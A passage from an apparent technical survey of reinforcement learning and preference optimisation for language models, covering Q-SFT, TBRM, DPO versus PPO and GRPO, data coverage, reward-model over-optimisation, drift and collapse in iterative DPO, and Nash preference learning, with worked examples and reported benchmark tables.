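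$$Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; p(a\mid s) \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a)\,\pi_D(a\mid s) \qquad \text{whenever } Q^*(s,a) \ge \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}$$

Both bounds are easy to check for the last action of an episode. The target there is Q\*, so p equals π_D Q\* plus leftover shares from other tokens. These shares are nonnegative, which gives the lower bound. They sum to at most (1 − π_D)/(|𝒜| − 1), which is less than (1 − π_D)Q\* under the condition, so p cannot exceed Q\*.

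The bound is less straightforward for earlier actions, because their targets divide by π_D. If the imitating model gives a token a probability of one in a million, a leftover share of one in 50,000 makes the ratio 20, although no real value can exceed 1. The bound therefore depends on excluding such rare tokens from the maximum.

The final policy is proportional to π_D e^{p/β}, with no division. In the example, A gets a bigger boost than B because 0.25 is more than 0.01, even though B is the better choice. The estimates are conservative in that a good token must be reasonably common before the policy favours it.

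Most of the language experiments used GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. In 20 Questions, where each wrong question loses a point, Q-SFT averaged −13.1, ILQL −14.2 and fine-tuning −17.3. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site that scores purchases from 0 to 1, Q-SFT scored 0.63, an offline actor-critic method 0.57 and fine-tuning 0.55. Q-SFT matched ILQL on Wordle. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks with images, ILQL did worse than fine-tuning on four of the six task types, while Q-SFT did better than both on all six. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a real difference.

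The most direct test of whether Q-SFT preserves more of what a model learned in pretraining used larger versions of GPT-2 and only a tenth of the 20 Questions data. Q-SFT's lead over ILQL grew with model size, as expected if it does preserve more. However, Q-SFT's targets still change during training, because each weight contains an estimate from a copy of the model. Only the form of the loss has changed, from squared error to cross-entropy.

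### TBRM: one residual for the whole response

Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM), from Yuan and colleagues, removes the frozen targets and needs only a final reward. It treats a language model's logits as Q-values, in the sense explained earlier: a logit is Q/β plus the log-probability under the reference policy. The value of a state is then

$$V_\theta(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{\text{logit}_\theta(s,a)}$$

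and Q_θ(s,a) equals V_θ(s) plus the implicit reward of the token. The Bellman residual of one token, which is the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, becomes

$$V_\theta(s_t) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - r_t - V_\theta(s_{t+1})$$

Classical residual minimisation would square this for every token, which requires a reward for every token. TBRM adds up the residuals first and squares the sum. The intermediate values cancel, just as they do in the derivation of DPO, and leave

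$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBRM}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\theta(x) + \hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

where r̂ is the implicit reward of the whole response. (The published loss is this one divided by β².) Because the probabilities leave the overall level of the logits free, TBRM can use that level at the first token to store the value of the prompt, and needs no critic.

In the two-token example, the rewards were 2 for aa, 0 for ab and 1 for the other two responses. Before training, every implicit reward is 0. If the stored value has risen to the average reward of 1, the residuals are −1 for aa, +1 for ab and 0 for the rest, so the next update makes aa more likely and ab less likely. Training ends when the stored value is 1.24 and the implicit rewards are 0.76 for aa, −1.24 for ab and −0.24 for the other two, which makes every residual zero. Only the optimal policy can do this, because the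 policy's probability for each response must then be the reference probability times e^{(r−V)/β}, and the probabilities of whole responses determine those of every token.

The gradient passes through V as well as through the policy. Yuan and colleagues show why this can matter with a small example. In a rescaled version of it, two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, β is 0.1, and the learner can choose between only two Q-functions, the correct one and one that rates both actions 0. It starts with the second, so the current value is 0. If that value is held fixed, the correct Q-function is off by 0.93 on both rewards, for a total squared error of 1.73. The wrong one is off by 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, for a total of 1, so the learner never switches. If the value changes along with the Q-function, the correct one has no error. With more Q-functions to choose from, a learner with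 a fixed value would at least move towards the better action.

### The convergence result

Suppose that training on N responses of H tokens ends with a loss within ε of the lowest possible one. The theorem bounds how far the resulting policy π̂ falls short of the optimum:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \tilde O\left(\sqrt{H\,C\left(\varepsilon + \frac{H^2 d}{N}\right)}\right)$$

Here d is the number of parameters, and C measures how well the data cover the states and actions that other policies would reach. The notation Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The data may come from any policy. The result requires that some setting of the parameters represents the optimal Q-function exactly, that the logits are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters, and that the current state and action determine the next state.

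C compares policies one step at a time, and Yuan and colleagues stress that this avoids multiplying probability ratios over the whole trajectory, which can grow exponentially with its length. This helps less for text, because a state contains all the earlier tokens, so the probability of reaching a late state is the probability of writing everything before it. If a policy makes each token of some response 1.1 times as likely as the data policy does, the ratio after 100 tokens is about 14,000. The bound is also far too loose to predict anything about a real model, since d would be in the billions and the experiments used responses to only about 100,000 prompts for N. The theorem does show that minimising the single squared residual leads to the right policy when the data and the optimisation are good enough, whereas Q-learning with a neural network has no comparable guarantee.

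The assumption about the next state does not hold in conversations, so the double-sampling problem returns there. ILQL and Q-SFT have no such theorem for neural networks, but they were built for tasks with unpredictable replies.

### TBRM against PPO and GRPO

Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 competition problems and used a program to check the final answers. They compared TBRM with PPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that uses group-relative advantages instead of a critic. Each training run lasted 760 steps, with 128 prompts per step. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the number of responses per prompt in brackets.

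| Model and method | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, PPO (1) | 11.4 | 4.5 | 46.6 | 72.2 | 26.8 | 36.0 | 32.9 |
| 1.5B, TBRM (1) | 13.2 | 5.6 | 48.6 | 72.2 | 27.2 | 35.7 | 33.8 |
| 1.5B, GRPO (4) | 13.0 | 7.1 | 49.9 | 71.2 | 28.7 | 37.5 | 34.6 |
| 1.5B, TBRM (4) | 14.3 | 6.9 | 52.0 | 72.2 | 30.5 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
| 7B, PPO (1) | 25.4 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 76.4 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 41.9 |
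| 7B, TBRM (1) | 24.1 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 36.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| 7B, GRPO (4) | 28.9 | 10.7 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 7B, TBRM (4) | 30.5 | 13.1 | 68.4 | 79.8 | 36.4 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

With the same number of responses, TBRM's average is about one point higher in each comparison, but it doesn't win on every benchmark. This is a small difference, since sampling error alone is nearly two points on MATH500, where each model answered 500 problems once. Tuning could also account for some of the gap, because the researchers mostly kept the recommended settings for PPO and GRPO but gave TBRM a learning rate at least twice PPO's. TBRM has a clearer advantage in memory and speed. On the 7B model with one response per prompt, it used a third less GPU memory than PPO and ran 1.3 times as fast.

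The experiments also leave TBRM's main theoretical advantage untested. The theorem allows data from any policy, but in every run the model trained on responses it had just written. Under those conditions, TBRM behaves much like a policy-gradient method. For one response, the loss falls fastest in the direction

$$\big(r - V_\theta - \hat r\big)\,\big[\nabla V_\theta + \beta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

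so the response becomes more likely when its reward exceeds a learned baseline plus a penalty for having moved away from the reference policy. The penalty was also very weak. With β = 0.002 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the optimal policy would favour correct answers over incorrect ones by a factor of about 10²¹⁷ more than the reference policy does.

### The same log-ratios as DPO

TBRM and DPO adjust the same quantity, the implicit reward r̂. TBRM fits it to observed rewards by squared error, and DPO fits it to preferences by logistic loss. TBRM can learn from a single response because it stores V, whereas DPO uses a second response to cancel V. Yuan and colleagues make the link explicit by subtracting the residuals of two responses to the same prompt, which gives the loss

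$$\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1) + r(x,y_2)\big)^2$$

IPO is the special case in which the reward gap is always ½. As in IPO, squared error gives the log-ratios a finite target. If response aa has a reward of 2 and ab has a reward of 0, TBRM stops pushing them apart once their implicit rewards differ by 2, whereas DPO may keep widening the gap.

Using observed rewards does not by itself fix DPO's other weakness, that preferred responses can lose probability. Suppose the data contain only aa and ab. The loss is zero if their implicit rewards are 0.76 and −1.24 and the stored value is 1.24, but it is also zero if the implicit rewards are −1 and −3 and the stored value is 3. In the second case, both responses have become less likely, and the probability has moved to unscored responses. The loss does not force the stored value to match the true value unless the data cover those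 other responses. Training on newly sampled responses provides this coverage, because a response that gains probability soon appears in the data and receives its own reward.

### Newer methods

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that value-based methods are harder to adapt to language models but can need fewer samples and make better use of off-policy data. It also describes Q♯, which leaves the policy frozen and adds learned Q-values to its logits during generation. Q♯ learns the distribution of future rewards, not only their average, which is useful because V depends on the average of e^{R/β} over the reference policy's completions. For example, if 20% of completions earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.2, but V is 0.84 when β = 0.1. Because the reference policy never changes, Q♯ has a fixed distribution to learn.

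Other recent work uses value functions to assist a policy gradient instead of replacing it. *Le Critique* (2026) trains a value function to predict the final reward from each partial response, using Monte Carlo targets without bootstrapping. The predictions serve as token-level baselines. Errors are less harmful in this role because a poor baseline makes the policy gradient noisier but leaves it correct on average, whereas an error in a Q-function used to tilt the logits directly changes what the model writes.

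*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) suggests that value functions have helped language models less than they helped earlier reinforcement learning because the usual training recipe gives them too little information. Its value function takes other attempts and their rewards as input when evaluating a partial response, and can be trained entirely on offline data. With this value function, an ordinary policy-gradient method improved the model quickly with little new data and outperformed the same method without it.

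## Which approach learns better from the same preferences

DPO and the standard pipeline, which trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning, can start from the same comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that under ideal conditions both methods have the same optimal policies, regardless of the number of comparisons or the outputs they cover. The policy and the reward model must be able to express the same rewards, the policy must be able to represent the optimum, and every optimisation must run to completion.

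Fitting a reward model and then training the policy on it with reinforcement learning usually gives better results than DPO, although information theory seems to favour DPO. People's judgements are the only evidence of what they want, and a reward model fitted to them can lose some of that information but cannot add any. New responses add none either if the same reward model judges them.

### Fresh data against the choice of loss

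In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with PPO on Llama-2-7B, using two preference datasets, HH-RLHF for general dialogue and SafeRLHF for safety. They also tested an iterative form of DPO, in which the policy writes new responses and a learned reward model labels them. Models not used in training scored the responses.

| Method | HH-RLHF reward | SafeRLHF, safe responses | SafeRLHF, helpfulness |
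|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 |

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. DPO also needed more preparation. On SafeRLHF, only 55.4% of its responses were safe until the researchers first trained the model on safe examples and removed pairs whose two responses had the same safety label.

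PPO differs from DPO both in its loss and in using fresh responses, so this comparison cannot show which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss (IPO) throughout and changed only the source of the responses. Their policies had 770 million parameters, and they used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The *offline* runs used a fixed dataset. In the *online* runs, the current policy wrote the responses, and a preference model trained on that same dataset judged them. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks, although the difference was small on two of them.

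In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied both the loss and how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the training responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, using a program to check the answers, and separately on chat, using an existing reward model. Math500 and NuminaMath scores are accuracy in percent, and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard answers.

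| Method | Update of the response writer | Math500 | NuminaMath | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 54.3 |

Using fresh data with the DPO loss raised scores by 5 points on Math500 and 12 on Arena-Hard. Switching to GRPO's loss then changed those scores by −0.6 and +3.9, and online DPO scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval 2. These results support the 2024 finding that offline DPO performs worse, but stale data accounts for more of the gap than the loss does.

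An extreme result from Xu and colleagues on competitive programming now looks less general. On one set of problems, CodeLlama-34B solved 15.2% after imitation training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after plain DPO. Test cases supplied the rewards, so the experiment did not test learning from human preferences. The preferred programs for plain DPO came from the dataset, and on a related benchmark iterative DPO also used dataset solutions when all the model's own attempts failed. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems where every attempt failed, which may be one reason DPO worked on their mathematics tasks.

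Their fresh responses also came with fresh labels, which did add information. Swamy and colleagues removed this advantage. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, and their reward model learned from the same comparisons as offline DPO, starting from the same checkpoint. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With the same loss and number of updates, online training beat offline training by 10–12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o. It even improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgements, so something other than new information must explain the gain.

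### Outputs missing from the dataset

One explanation is that the two approaches need different data coverage. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem by Song and colleagues showing that DPO needs data covering the outputs of every policy that training might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the optimal policy's outputs. PPO applies the KL penalty to outputs the current policy generates, whereas the DPO loss does not penalize probability that moves to outputs outside the dataset.

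Xu and colleagues give an extreme example in which the reference policy never produces C and the only comparison favours A over B. A policy that produces C 90% of the time and A otherwise minimises the DPO loss, but PPO could not learn this policy because its penalty for producing C would be infinite. In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, both DPO and a reward model overrated some responses missing from the preference data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's penalty kept such responses unlikely.

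Coverage does not seem to fully explain the advantage of online training. Tang and colleagues saved all the outputs of an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Although this data had the same coverage as the online run, it helped little on three of the four tasks. Training on the same data in its original order reproduced the online run, and light shuffling did no harm. A comparison therefore seems to help most when the current policy is likely to produce the responses being compared. Pairs made up entirely of responses from the strong final policy barely improved the starting model, while pairs that included a response from the starting model worked better.

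Coverage mattered more under other conditions. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the better response, training on the shuffled data matched online training. With IPO, larger policies trained on the shuffled data also came closer to online results in two of three tasks. Swamy and colleagues object that DPO with an explicit KL penalty on fresh samples still falls short of fully online methods, and that their own online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation.

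### Rewards and policies that the model cannot represent

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it may be unable to represent the optimal policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows the consequences using a model with one parameter, θ. The model writes A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making A more likely makes B less likely. Let the true rewards be 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The reference policy has θ = 0, and I set β = 1 below to keep the arithmetic short.

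Suppose the dataset is unlimited and contains every pair, but nearly all of its comparisons are between A and C. The true reward gap between these two is 1, and DPO matches it by moving θ to 1. That also makes B, the best response, much less likely.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (θ = 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO (θ = 1) | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
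| Best available (θ ≈ −1) | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

DPO ends up worse than the model it started from, even with full coverage and perfect optimisation. A separate reward model could learn all three rewards from the same data, and reinforcement learning would then move θ to about −1. If most comparisons were between A and B, DPO would also move towards B. DPO's outcome therefore depends on how often the dataset compares each pair, which has nothing to do with how good the responses are.

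This argument assumes that the reward model has no such limits. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyzed the other cases, assuming unlimited data. If only the policy is too limited, the standard pipeline does at least as well as DPO, and online data does not always let DPO match it. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as the pipeline. If both are too limited, either method can do better. When the policy and reward model can express exactly the same rewards, the pipeline and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

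They checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, the standard pipeline performed better than online DPO. When they instead trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO performed better.

For language models, Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be weaker than the reward model. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a DPO policy has to represent the optimal Q-value of every token, which also depends on how the reference policy would continue. Even if the reward depends on only a few features, the Q-values can depend on many. In a simplified two-token task with d features, only k of which affect the reward, the reward model's squared error after n comparisons shrinks like (k log d)/n, and DPO's shrinks like d/n. With 1,000 features,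 10 of which affect the reward, these rates are 69/n and 1,000/n.

The faster rate requires a search over small sets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. The error bound for a practical estimator shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, and in this example it becomes weaker than DPO's beyond about 14,500 comparisons, ignoring constants. The experiments give more direct support for learning a reward model. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, GPT-2 Large learned the preferences more accurately when trained as a reward model than when trained with DPO, especially when data were scarce.

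Gopalan and colleagues try to fix DPO instead. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty steers these numbers towards the part of the reward that does not affect which policy is best among those the model can represent, so training no longer distorts the policy to fit that part. After training on a general preference dataset, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly with AuxDPO, 27.1% with DPO and 25.4% before training. They did not compare AuxDPO with a reward model plus reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the gap between DPO and that approach it would close.

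### Whether judging is easier than generating

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good reward function can be simpler than a good policy. In a maze, for example, a reward function only has to check that a route avoids the walls and reaches the exit, while a policy has to choose the right direction in every cell. If the reward function is simpler, and networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples, the reward model will generalise better from the same comparisons, even without greater capacity. Reinforcement learning then adds no information, but it narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies that fit the comparisons.

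Online training may do better than offline DPO because judging a summary is easier than writing one. Two experiments tested this explanation on tasks where judging should be no easier than generating. When summaries had only two words, online training improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. In the other experiment, the reward was the overlap between a summary and a hidden reference text, so a judge would need to know the reference text, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement there. On ordinary summaries, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several candidates about as well as larger ones did, which suggests that judging them is fairly simple.

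The two-word result also fits the coverage explanation, because a dataset can cover short outputs more easily than long ones. In the route-finding experiment by Razin and colleagues, the model learned to judge routes without learning to generate them. The difficulty of generating therefore cannot by itself explain why implicit rewards are often less accurate.

A policy's accuracy at classifying preference pairs is also a poor guide to the quality of its responses. Tang and colleagues used their trained policies to classify the original preference pairs. The offline policies classified 60–70% of them correctly and the online policies at most about half, yet the online policies produced better responses.

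### Errors and costs of the reinforcement-learning stage

A good reward model helps only if reinforcement learning can make use of it, and that depends heavily on the training settings. Xu and colleagues showed this by training CodeLlama-34B on programming problems of varying difficulty. On the introductory test problems, with five attempts at each, the model solved 38.6% before PPO and 18.0% after a basic version of it, so testing only that version would have suggested that reinforcement learning does harm. Rescaling the advantages brought the rate back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%.

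A weak reward model can also limit PPO. Shi and colleagues note that the original DPO paper, which reported that DPO matched or beat PPO, used a relatively weak one. Offline DPO's results also depend on tuning, and Swamy and colleagues obtained much higher scores from it than earlier studies had.

Online DPO needs no critic and trains on only two responses per prompt, but like PPO it needs new responses to be written and judged throughout training. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO scored 58.9% on Math500 when the model writing the responses was updated every 100 steps, as good as with an update at every step. Developers can generate the responses for such an interval in parallel. On chat, the same interval made training unstable. Offline DPO still needs the least computing power, and in comparisons where each method gets the same human judgements, the online method usually gets more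 computing power.

### Over-optimisation

In both families, output quality can fall while the training objective improves. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses has a flaw, and the reward model mistakenly rates those responses 5 points above all others. Under the optimal policy for this reward model, 13% of responses have the flaw when β = 1 and 96% when β = 0.5, so the measured reward rises as the responses get worse.

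Tang and colleagues found that, with and without online data, the policy's win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. In the online runs, the preference model also became less accurate as the policy's responses grew less like those the preference model was trained on.

Xu and colleagues proved that, with exact optimisation, every policy PPO can reach through a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss. So although DPO has no separate reward model, it can arrive at the same flawed policies as PPO, as well as others that PPO's penalty would rule out. The summarization model described earlier, whose win rate fell as DPO made extra passes over the data, is a practical example.

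A reward can also fail to measure abilities that matter for other tasks. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on chat alone, the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 32.0% to 62.8%, but its Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together gave a win rate of 65.6% and an accuracy of 57.3%. The chat reward model also gave higher scores to long answers, and responses grew longer during training. To limit this effect, the researchers used a length-corrected reward to choose which version of the model to keep.

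### What published training recipes use

Developers have not settled on one approach. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Nemotron-4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. In his reading of the evidence, these methods perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but developers keep using them because they are simple and make it quick to try out new data, and because the choice of method affects the result less than the data and the starting model do.

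Reinforcement learning dominates where a program can check the answer. Tülu 3 combines the two approaches, using DPO for preferences and online reinforcement learning for checkable tasks. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, used GRPO at scale on checkable tasks and, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out, also on tasks without checkable answers. Lambert expects the rise of reasoning models, which developers train mainly with reinforcement learning, to bring new investment in using it for preferences too. In the long term, he expects this to make reinforcement learning infrastructure more robust and to secure reinforcement learning's lead over DPO.

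## Repeated rounds of preference training: drift, cycles and convergence

Developers often run DPO in a few large rounds, each on fresh data, which is called *iterative DPO*. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to every prompt, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs. The next round starts from the newly trained policy.

Each round changes the data and can leave the reward model out of date, so Ziegler and colleagues kept retraining theirs. *PrefPI* (2026), a robotics paper, also retrains the reward models for its comparison methods in every round. Developers may also replace the reference policy between rounds, which changes the DPO objective.

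### A fixed or a moving reference policy

With a fixed reference policy, every round has the same goal. If the rewards are exact and training reaches the optimum, the first round arrives at the best policy under the KL penalty and later rounds leave it there. Many developers instead use the final policy of each round as the reference for the next. With exact rewards, this gives

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

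T rounds with a penalty of β therefore give the same result as one round with a penalty of β/T. The table continues the earlier example of three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After round 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| After round 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| After round 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

C would stay at 53% with a fixed reference, but with a moving one it reaches 93% after three rounds and more than 99.9% after ten. Each round's penalty covers only the distance moved in that round, so nothing limits the total distance from the original model.

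Sometimes a developer wants the policy to drift. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is good and has a reward of 1, while the rest have a reward of 0. With β = 1, a fixed reference keeps the good response at 0.27% no matter how many rounds follow. With a moving reference, its odds grow by a factor of 2.7 per round, and it makes up more than half of all responses after seven rounds. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026), which analyses a related method based on weighted imitation, likewise notes that extra passes over old samples only fit those samples more closely, whereas a new round draws its samples from a better policy. Neither extra passes nor new rounds help if the original policy gives the good response a probability of zero.

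*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives another reason to update the reference model. Its later training stages use preferred responses that the original model would almost never write. If the policy learns to produce such responses often, its KL divergence from a fixed reference can become arbitrarily large.

Training rounds are imperfect in practice, and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds the effect of their errors when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound compares the average policy over T rounds with drawing K responses from the original policy and keeping the best. The average policy falls short by at most (β log K)/T plus an error term. With β = 0.1 and K = 16, the first term is 0.09 after three rounds and 0.03 after ten. The error term depends on the average training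 loss and on how well the data cover the policy's responses, and adding rounds does not reduce it.

Developers can also mix the two kinds of reference. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a reference proportional to

$$\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$$

where α = 0 gives a fixed reference and α = 1 a fully moving one. With exact rewards, the policy settles where a single round with a penalty of β(1 − α) would put it. In the example, α = 0.5 gives C a probability of 80%, and α = 0.9 gives it more than 99.9%. Keeping a small share of the original model in the reference therefore stops unlimited drift, but can still allow a great deal.

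### Drift in practice

Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO with a moving reference on Llama-3.2-3B in *TPMM-DPO*, using dialogues about helpfulness. After each round, the policy generated new responses and a reward model labelled them. Fu and Xue then swapped some labels at random to simulate labelling mistakes. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1-nano preferred the policy's response to the starting model's.

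| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

The policy improved in every round with clean labels, but peaked in the second round when 10% of labels were swapped. Its win rate then fell from 61.5% to 59.7%, which could be chance, since the test had only 1,000 prompts. But on a second dataset the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, and a length-corrected win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% to 23.4%.

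Fu and Xue's remedy is to build the reference by averaging the weights of the policies from all rounds so far, in learned proportions. With 10% of labels swapped, this raised the third-round win rate to 68.4%, compared with 63.7% for a plain average. This is an easier test than a real judge would be, because random errors partly cancel out, whereas a judge that always overrates the same flaw will do so in every round.

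*BideDPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in image generation, where quality rose for three rounds and slipped in the fourth. The suggested explanation is that the model had begun to fit the quirks of its automated judge. The model's own outputs had also become less varied as training data, and the better and worse images in each pair had become harder to tell apart.

The starting point of each round also matters. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) used DPO to give Qwen3-4B-Instruct various traits and then ran further rounds. Two traits, labelled "lucky" and "bliss", grew stronger when each round continued from the latest model, and in some runs they became extreme. This mostly did not happen when every round restarted from the original model. The model's sentences also became much shorter, whereas the chat reward model that Lanchantin and colleagues used made responses longer.

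### Why variety disappears

Chen, He and colleagues proved that a policy can lose its variety even when every label is correct. They analysed IPO, in which the reward for a response is its chance of beating a sampled opponent. Their theorem assumes that responses have a consistent ranking and that preferences between them don't weaken as they get further apart in that ranking. If the latest policy fully replaces the reference after each round, the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety, eventually starts to fall every round, and the policy ends up always writing the top response. Keeping part of the original reference prevents complete collapse, but a lower β, a larger α and a larger share of on-policy data all bring the policy closer to collapse.

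To test this, they used human ratings to build 4,924 sets of such preferences, each covering four responses, and applied the exact update formula 3,000 times. Entropy fell to nearly zero as α rose or β fell. The simulations used no language model, so they show where exact updates lead but not how quickly a real model would get there. Collapse may be harmless when a question has only one good answer, but it is a problem when users want variety, and it leaves the judge with nothing new to compare.

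### Exploration across rounds

In ordinary online DPO, the judge sees only responses that the policy already tends to write. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, explain that the policy may therefore need exponentially many rounds to find an excellent but unusual response when β is small. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and β = 0.1. If the reference policy writes the good response once in 22,000 attempts, the optimal policy writes it half the time. But the policy has to sample about 22,000 responses before the good one is likely to appear.

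Exploration methods deliberately sample less familiar responses. XPO, which Nan and colleagues describe, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy. A similar online method by Mei and colleagues reverses the sign of the extra term in their offline method, described earlier. Training then favours rewards under which the best policy would score highly, so the policy samples responses that might be very good.

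Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, trains a separate policy to explore by writing the responses about which existing comparisons give the least information. The main policy then maximises its lead over the previous round's policy, under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks like d/√n after n comparisons. However, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward gap, from 4 for a gap of zero to about 22,000 for a gap of 10.

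### When no response is best

Suppose now that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The best response to a policy that always writes A is to always write C. The best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A. Training that repeatedly switches to the best response therefore cycles through the three forever. Each new policy beats the previous one 90% of the time, but the policy returns to its starting point every three rounds.

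A reward model does not break the cycle. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, every response wins half of its comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same reward. If the data come from a policy that mostly writes A, the model rates C highest. Once the policy has moved to C, a model fitted to fresh data rates B highest. Retraining the reward model in every round, the usual remedy when it becomes outdated, therefore keeps the cycle going.

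In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) trace this to a general property of reward models. A reward implicitly compares a response with the others in the training data, so it depends on which policy wrote them. Munos and colleagues instead train a *preference model*, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its predictions do not depend on which policy wrote the training responses.

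Cycles can arise even if every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cycles in human preference data. According to Munos and colleagues, researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences.

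The choice of opponents matters even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. Against opponents drawn equally from all three, counting a response's meetings with itself as ties, B wins 66% of the time and A wins 51%. IPO would therefore favour B, although A beats both B and C. Chen, He and colleagues prove that no fixed way of sampling opponents avoids this kind of error for all preferences. They also prove that, if one response beats all the others, some way of sampling opponents puts it first.

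### The Nash equilibrium of a preference game

One way to avoid relying on a particular set of opponents is to judge a policy by its result against the strongest one:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

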